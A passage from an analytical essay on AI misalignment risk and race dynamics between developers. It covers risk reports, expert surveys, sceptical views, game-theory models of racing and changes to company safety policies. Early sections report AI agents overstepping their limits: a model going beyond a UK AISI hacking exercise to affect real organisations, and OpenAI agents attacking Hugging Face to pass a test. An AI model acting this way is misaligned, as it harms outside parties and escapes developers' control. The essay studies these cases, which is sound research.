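A false belief about internet access is a less plausible explanation in a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds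 to limit hacking, so the figure doesn't describe what customers would see, but those safeguards don't change what the model tries to do.

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much larger search, with more reassuring results. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe as the four. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, and in most of the transcripts Claude probably had no reason or opportunity to break into anything. The British test shows what a model may do when it has both, and a superintelligence would rarely lack opportunities.

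The behaviour also seems to extend beyond two developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents in the report, across all the major AI companies.

### Why the risk is low for now

Despite these incidents, Anthropic considers the present risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, and METR agrees. Their reasons matter more than the rating.

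Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes several kinds of misalignment, including some the company already knows about and some that may appear only in particular contexts. The most dangerous kind is severe, undetected and affects a model's behaviour in every context. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and its own alignment tests. It also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might have hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its risk rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

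In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic's risk rating was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

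Reassurance based on what models cannot yet do gets weaker as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the danger that AI systems might greatly speed up AI research. METR, which had much fuller access this time, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

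METR's independence is also open to question. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, which drew only on the company's internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight", but say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. If these ties bias METR's judgement, they probably do so in the companies' favour, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement.

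In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also warned the public in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed loss of control, possibly ending in human extinction, among the risks, and wrote that AI companies know a good deal about these risks that they have little obligation to share. Insiders may know things that outsiders don't, but outsiders cannot inspect the evidence behind their opinions. The signatories also hoped that people could adequately reduce the risks, so they were not predicting near-certain disaster.

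### What AI researchers expect

Grace, whose objections to the case for catastrophe recur in this debate, also led the best-known survey of expert opinion, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (published in a journal in 2025). In late 2023, she and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

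It is remarkable that so many people believe this about their own field, but the median answer was only 5% or 10%, again depending on the wording. The higher median came from people who were asked only about disasters caused by a loss of control, even though these cannot be more likely than disasters from AI in general. Different respondents answered the two versions, and the result suggests that their numbers were rough impressions more than calculations.

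The survey has other limits. About 15% of the people contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less willing to answer than others. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. The answers also predate the agents of 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the same survey's forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that estimates of when AGI will arrive have since moved much earlier.

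The survey question also covered the overall chance of disaster, including futures where nobody builds superintelligence, whereas the choice of builder depends on the risk if someone does build it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster, all of it from superintelligence, and a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence must put the risk at 20% if it is built. Even after this adjustment, most respondents would be far below the 90% or more that MIRI's research leadership expects without aggressive government action.

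### The sceptical case

People who doubt that misalignment will lead to catastrophe object to different steps in the argument. Grace questions whether AI systems will be the kind of agent that tries to control everything. Her simplest example of goal-directed behaviour is a thermostat, which keeps a room warm but never searches for new ways to do so. A thermostat at the other extreme would upgrade the house and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Many useful machines could be closer to the ordinary thermostat, reliably pushing towards a result in ordinary conditions without using every possible means to achieve it.

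Grace also thinks that commercial pressure may favour such machines. If systems closer to the mining empire tend to do damage, customers will avoid them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. A system with inconsistent preferences would also not necessarily make them consistent. She imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It could revise its view of oranges and remain just as inconsistent.

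The Hugging Face incident counts against part of Grace's argument. Hundreds of agents searched for new and strange ways to pass a test, which the simpler machines she describes would not do. OpenAI called the main model the "highly-persistent internal model". But it was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell and withdrew after the attack, so the incident does not refute her point about commercial pressure. The strength of that point will depend on whether customers can get persistence without this kind of behaviour, because persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

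The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. In their view, the danger comes from a system's power rather than its intelligence, and people decide how much power it gets. They argue that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. They would rather control AI than rely on it being aligned, using familiar measures such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

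Events since then fit poorly with the claim about power. OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody at the company had decided to give them, and the company did not notice. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security failures made the attack possible and that ordinary measures ended it. Their proposed controls would have helped if OpenAI had applied them properly. The incident also shows that AI agents do sometimes pursue unintended goals on a large scale and against their developers' known wishes. No one has seen this lead to catastrophe, so that part remains speculative.

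The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do everything people fear. Rendall and colleagues cite his view that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite him among the sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Fearon is writing about whether one state could use AI to dominate the others, but a misaligned system that tried to take power by force would face the same obstacles, which would give people more time to react. These obstacles would help less if the system did not need force because governments and companies already depended on it.

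None of these arguments shows that developers can align a superintelligence. Fearon, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that misalignment would do limited or reversible damage, and Grace argues that it might be milder than people fear. If they are right, the builder's skill and caution would matter a great deal, because the builder would have time to use them.

### Does the risk differ between developers?

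The evidence so far isn't enough to rank the companies' models. Anthropic's model overstepped in 9 of 43 runs of a British test, and about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack during a test that OpenAI ran, but the tasks, safeguards and number of agents were all different. Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that doesn't search.

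The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade the leading companies' safety practices. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek came last with an F. No company scored above a D on existential safety, the index's term for plans to keep very powerful AI safe. The overall grades suggest that some companies take much more care than others, but the low marks for existential safety suggest that this care may not be enough for superintelligence. Nobody knows how to convert these grades into a probability of misalignment.

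There are good reasons to expect the leading companies' misalignment risks to be linked, since the companies use much the same training methods and have had similar incidents. But linked risks can still differ in size, and the argument that the winner doesn't matter holds only if the difference is tiny. No existing test could measure the risk from a superintelligence precisely enough to show this, so the assumption of equal risk has to rest on the belief that everyone's risk is close to 100%.

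### How close to certainty?

Grace breaks the basic case for catastrophe into three parts: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be very bad by human standards, and such systems will be able to take control of the future. If each part is 90% likely given the parts before it, the whole argument is about 73% likely. That is alarming, but it leaves a substantial chance that who builds the AI matters. For the whole argument to be 99% likely, each part would have to be about 99.7% likely.

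Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps, and that they tend to forget other routes to the same result. The warning is fair, because a superintelligence might cause a disaster without fitting Grace's three parts, for instance if people gradually handed control to systems they no longer understood. But other routes raise the total probability only to the extent that they are likely, and none of the evidence from 2026 supports a figure anywhere near 99%.

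That evidence makes it harder to defend a low estimate of the chance that advanced AI will be misaligned. Several leading companies have now had models that knowingly overstepped their instructions, whereas before 2026 a sceptic could say that large-scale misalignment existed mainly in thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. METR expects no catastrophe yet mainly because the models are not capable enough. The greatest uncertainty is whether developers can correct these tendencies in current systems and whether the corrections will hold in much stronger ones. OpenAI's failed repair in early July is a bad sign, but the company was trying to fix a security weakness and had not yet tried to retrain the model.

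A reasonable person could still put the risk almost anywhere from a few per cent to 90%, and the difference matters a great deal in practice. In the earlier example with builders A and B, if the risk is 10% for both, A's victory is worth 0.45 more than B's and 0.3 more than not building. If the risk is 90% for both, A's victory is worth only 0.05 more than B's, and not building is much better than either.

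## Does racing make misalignment more likely?

These calculations treat the risk of misalignment as fixed by the technology, but it may depend on how developers behave, which may in turn depend on who is competing with them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. As head of Anthropic, he stands to benefit if people believe that a careful company can build AI safely.

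If he is right, though, the risk of misalignment is a poor reason to call governance irrelevant. Suppose competition makes developers less careful, and carelessness makes misalignment more likely. Part of the risk would then come from the rules and incentives that developers work under, so governance would help create it. Most of the evidence concerns the first step, the effect of competition on how careful developers are.

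### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model of the problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
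- µ (the Greek letter mu) measures how much skill matters compared with haste. When µ is large, cutting corners rarely makes up for a lack of skill.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

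Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Because the winner also receives 0 in a disaster, every team has a selfish reason to be careful.

In a race with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, two teams compete without knowing how capable they or their rivals are. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. But if one lowers its safety to 0.82, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67% and its expected value rises to 0.54, even though its AI would now cause a disaster 18% of the time. The careful team's expected value falls to 0.33, so it has reason to lower its safety too. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team repeatedly reduces its precautions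 a little.

The ratchet stops at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. To find it, suppose that a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. On the other hand, its AI is now riskier by ε in the share of races, 1/*n*, that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

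*s* × *e* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, which gives *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the answer is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. For the two teams here it is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were careful, but neither would gain by being careful alone. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so competition causes all of the risk in this example.

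### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
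| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always means less risk, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less to gain from a gamble. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

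More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. When skill is fairly important (µ = 2), two bitter rivals run no risk if they know nothing about anyone's capability, but a 42% risk if they know everyone's. This is because a team that can see how close its rival is knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

Suppose everyone knows the leader is ahead by *D*. The second team can win only if its safety is more than *D* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − *D* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as *D* ÷ *e*, capped at 1, without tempting its rival to overtake. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, and disaster follows 70% of the time. A lead of 0.8 reduces that to 20%.

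This result supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead gives the leader a margin of safety. But enmity matters as much as the lead. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. At full enmity, the leader would need twice that lead to be as careful. Rules on who builds superintelligence could therefore cancel out their own benefit if they widen a country's lead in a way that antagonises its rival.

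Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which would reduce enmity or the number of teams. They think the importance of skill depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour research in which taking risks brings little advantage. In this model, governments and companies can change several of the causes of disaster.

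### Races that luck can decide

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this in a model of two states. Each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety, and the chance that state 1 wins is:

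exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

The new quantity, *m*, measures how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead in performance by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10 and 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* increases without limit, the model becomes the Armstrong model.

In both models, enmity makes a race more dangerous, and states take the fewest risks when they don't know even their own capability. When a race is very decisive and enmity is high, both models also find more danger when all states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the opposite for less decisive races. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became safer once *m* fell below about 6. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a state little, so two states that know they are close can both be careful. A state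 that knows it is weak but doesn't know its rival's capability is slower to stop cutting corners.

Openness is therefore not always dangerous, contrary to what the Armstrong model seemed to suggest, but it could become dangerous late in a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. They point to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it began spending heavily. It later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This is only modest evidence of recklessness, because his colleagues had calculated that this was improbable.

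A false belief about a rival can be enough to start a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win. If they are right, the United States may be giving up precautions to beat a rival that isn't racing. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot confirm it.

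The effect of a larger lead on risk may depend on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap between rivals reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, similarly implies that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead is about the United States and China, and the more hostile they are, the less these results support it.

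Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each state then benefits less from its own care, and both take more risks. This version seems closer to current AI development, because even a company in third place can run a dangerous test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won a race.

Both models assume that greater safety means slower development and that a developer willing to go slower can reduce the risk. Their results follow from those assumptions and are not evidence that AI development works this way. We would have to observe how people behave to know whether the assumptions hold.

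### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research without seeing what the others have chosen. It can keep its actions or its research secret. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI. When a team deploys it, a facilitator judges how safe it is likely to be, and a roll of the dice decides the outcome.

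When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much time telling governments how important AI safety was, but put most of their research into capability and rushed to fill the gaps in safety near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its system the option of waiting, but no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one usually broke the agreement in secret. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

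Outcomes in the games often improved when governments cooperated, or when players paused development before reaching AGI and used the time to check that their systems were safe. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, though perhaps sometimes only to win influence.

The players knew more about the danger than most people do. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. If even these players wouldn't wait, executives with investors to satisfy might find it even harder. On the other hand, a bad dice roll has no real consequences, and players who have spent an afternoon building an AI probably want to see what it does.

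The research has other weaknesses. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They built the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks, and deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. They also decided how neglecting safety would affect the odds of disaster. The games are therefore evidence about how people behave in a race, but not about whether racing makes AI systems more misaligned.

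### Company promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also written competition into their safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment.

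Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The old policy committed the company not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

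Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, because it fears that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful team in the Armstrong model, whose expected value falls to 0.33, has the same problem.

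In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

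Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race with a careless competitor, though it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations as well. The policy partly resembles the Armstrong model with public information, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But the model's leader takes no precautions in a tie, while Anthropic plans to maintain a set of safeguards whatever its rivals do.

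In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition for the change: tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to provide. On the last point, it cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards, though GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was rather negative.

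People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If this defence holds, the original promise was weaker than it looked, because it already depended on what competitors did.

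These cases are good evidence that competition affects the rules companies write for themselves, even at a company that takes the danger seriously. They are much weaker evidence that racing makes misalignment more likely. Many of the rules concern people who might steal a model or use it to make weapons, and nobody has shown that either revision made any model more likely to pursue unintended goals. The effect on misalignment would come later, if a company that had promised to wait found a problem and continued because a competitor was close behind.

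### Can safety help a company win?

Some people think competition can also make AI safer, because customers, employees and investors prefer companies they trust. Anthropic originally hoped to start a "race to the top" by encouraging other companies to adopt safety policies similar to its own. This happened to some extent. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish theirs. It also found that it could introduce stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, without waiting for others to do the same.

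*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic did this while facing competition, which no team in Intelligence Rising would do. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because share prices move for many reasons. Investors might, for example, have been impressed that the model was capable enough to make Anthropic hesitate to release it.

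The Armstrong model can accommodate this optimistic view. If customers reward safety enough that it slows a team down only half as much, the effect is the same as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities and start at µ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. If neither knows either team's capability, it falls from 50% to zero. If a good reputation attracted so much money and talent that the careful team was also the fastest, safety and speed would not conflict.

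However, customers can reward only what they can see. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, as Grace assumes in the argument about commercial pressure, but not a system that behaves well only because it hasn't yet had a chance to misbehave. A company that delays a release can still train the model further or use it internally, and customers have little influence over either. Customers also wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, which would affect people who had never used the product.

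Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. The race to the top worked best for published frameworks and for safeguards that one company could manage alone. It worked less well for the most demanding protections, which Anthropic now says may require collective action. Competition may therefore encourage easy, visible precautions and discourage demanding ones that outsiders can't check. Research into a model's actual goals probably falls in the second category, which is a reason to worry about the effect of racing on misalignment in particular.

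### If no speed is slow enough

Both models assume that a developer who gives up enough speed can make its AI completely safe. MIRI would reject that assumption for anything like present methods. To relax it, let *θ* (theta) be the chance that even a perfectly careful team would make its AI safe, so that the chance of a good outcome is *θ* × *s* instead of *s*. This reduces the value of winning and of being careful by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same level of safety as before.

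In the first example, where racing reduces safety from 1 to 0.5, the results are:

| Chance that perfect care would succeed (*θ*) | Chance of a good outcome without racing | Chance of a good outcome with racing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Racing halves the chance of success in every row but the last. But when *θ* is 10%, ending the race prevents only five disasters in a hundred cases, and ninety still happen. If alignment cannot be solved at any speed, a slower race only delays the disaster. The extra years would still matter to the people who lived through them, but only a decision not to build superintelligence would prevent the disaster.

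Few pessimists go that far. Yudkowsky and MIRI do not call alignment impossible. Their view is closer to saying that *θ* is almost zero at any speed a race would allow, but might be much higher after decades of work. On that view, stretching a two-year race to four years would achieve very little, and a careful winner would probably be as likely to fail as a careless one. The competitors would have to stop racing altogether for long enough to learn how to align a superintelligence, which nobody now knows how to do.

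## Does fear of misalignment lead rivals to stop or to race?

A government that thinks superintelligence might escape human control has good reason not to build it, but also good reason to fear that a less careful rival will. The same worry can therefore lead it to stop or to race, depending on how much worse it thinks losing control would be than losing to its rival, and on what it expects that rival to do.

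### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously in his argument for racing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", because it can "cash in" part of the lead to do extra alignment work when progress is fastest. A country two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still come first. He also expects the lead to let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

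Speed might also help alignment research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but describes the argument that researchers need advanced systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over. Advanced systems may also eventually do much of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research, and a delay would achieve less than its supporters hope.

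They reply that racing leaves less time for safety work at each stage. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose most of their value if a developer can't stop because of competition when a system fails them. A lead makes alignment easier only if the leader uses it to slow down. Anthropic promises to do something like this when it is clearly ahead, but no team in the Intelligence Rising games chose to wait.

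Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work in international politics. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The United States would also have to want a safety regime. They see little sign that the Trump administration, whose announced goal is "global AI dominance", cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

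*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that letting AI systems take over AI research at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. It warns that officials might still accept a double-digit percentage risk of this if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable, and recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million, about 33,000 times lower than a 10% risk.

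Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, show how a government could reason its way to such a gamble. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. Holding back then looks twice as dangerous as building, so the United States builds. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China going ahead to 5%, the United States would hold back, with its 10% estimate unchanged.

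### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the popular version of this argument, which is that we would like to stop, but then someone worse would build the AI. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Two governments would break an unenforced agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma they would keep it if each was confident enough that the other would too.

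The same race can be either. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, imagine two countries that each choose a steady or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. A steady country with an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, which covers misalignment, misuse and war between great powers. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

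(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 2. When *c* is 1, both countries accelerate. When *c* is 3, neither wants to accelerate first, so a mutual slowdown is stable.

In this model, a greater danger can help two countries slow down together, but it never gives one of them a reason to slow down alone. A country whose rival is accelerating incurs *c* whatever it does, so it may as well improve its own chance of winning, even if *c* is 1,000.

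Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round, and in which countries earn something from AI in the meantime. When countries stick to one path throughout, a mutual slowdown is stable if:

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < interim return from steady development − interim return from accelerating alone

Here *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With the numbers above and a *c* of 1, the expression in square brackets is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, steady development has to earn only 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. A slowdown is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems far away, which is also when governments have the least reason to want one. Steady development seems unlikely to earn more at all, given how much money investors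 are now putting into faster progress.

Countries that can react to each other can also cooperate by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat works only if each country would notice the other accelerating. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

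Katzke and Futerman argue that people who favor racing should, by their own assumptions, see the race as a trust dilemma. They usually favor racing because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but a system able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Such a sudden advantage probably requires a very fast takeoff, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Aguirre argues that rivals would also have reason to attack the project or steal its results. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country, so winning the race might not preserve American democracy.

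In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone receives 2, and the other receives 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification of an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

That conclusion depends on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to racing alone. Aschenbrenner would presumably put it above 10, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, so to settle this disagreement they need the dangers of war and domestic tyranny as well as the risk of misalignment.

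Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs as the racers see them, in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal the leading model, train their own on its answers, or sabotage the data centre. A small lead might also have little military value.

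After these changes, racing against a restrained rival brings the same payoff as holding back, while racing against a racing rival still brings 1 instead of 0. A government that takes the payoffs literally should therefore still race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country's own decision affects what its rival does, because racing can convince others that they have to race as well. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, because they think no government could be certain of that.

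### Weighing defeat against disaster

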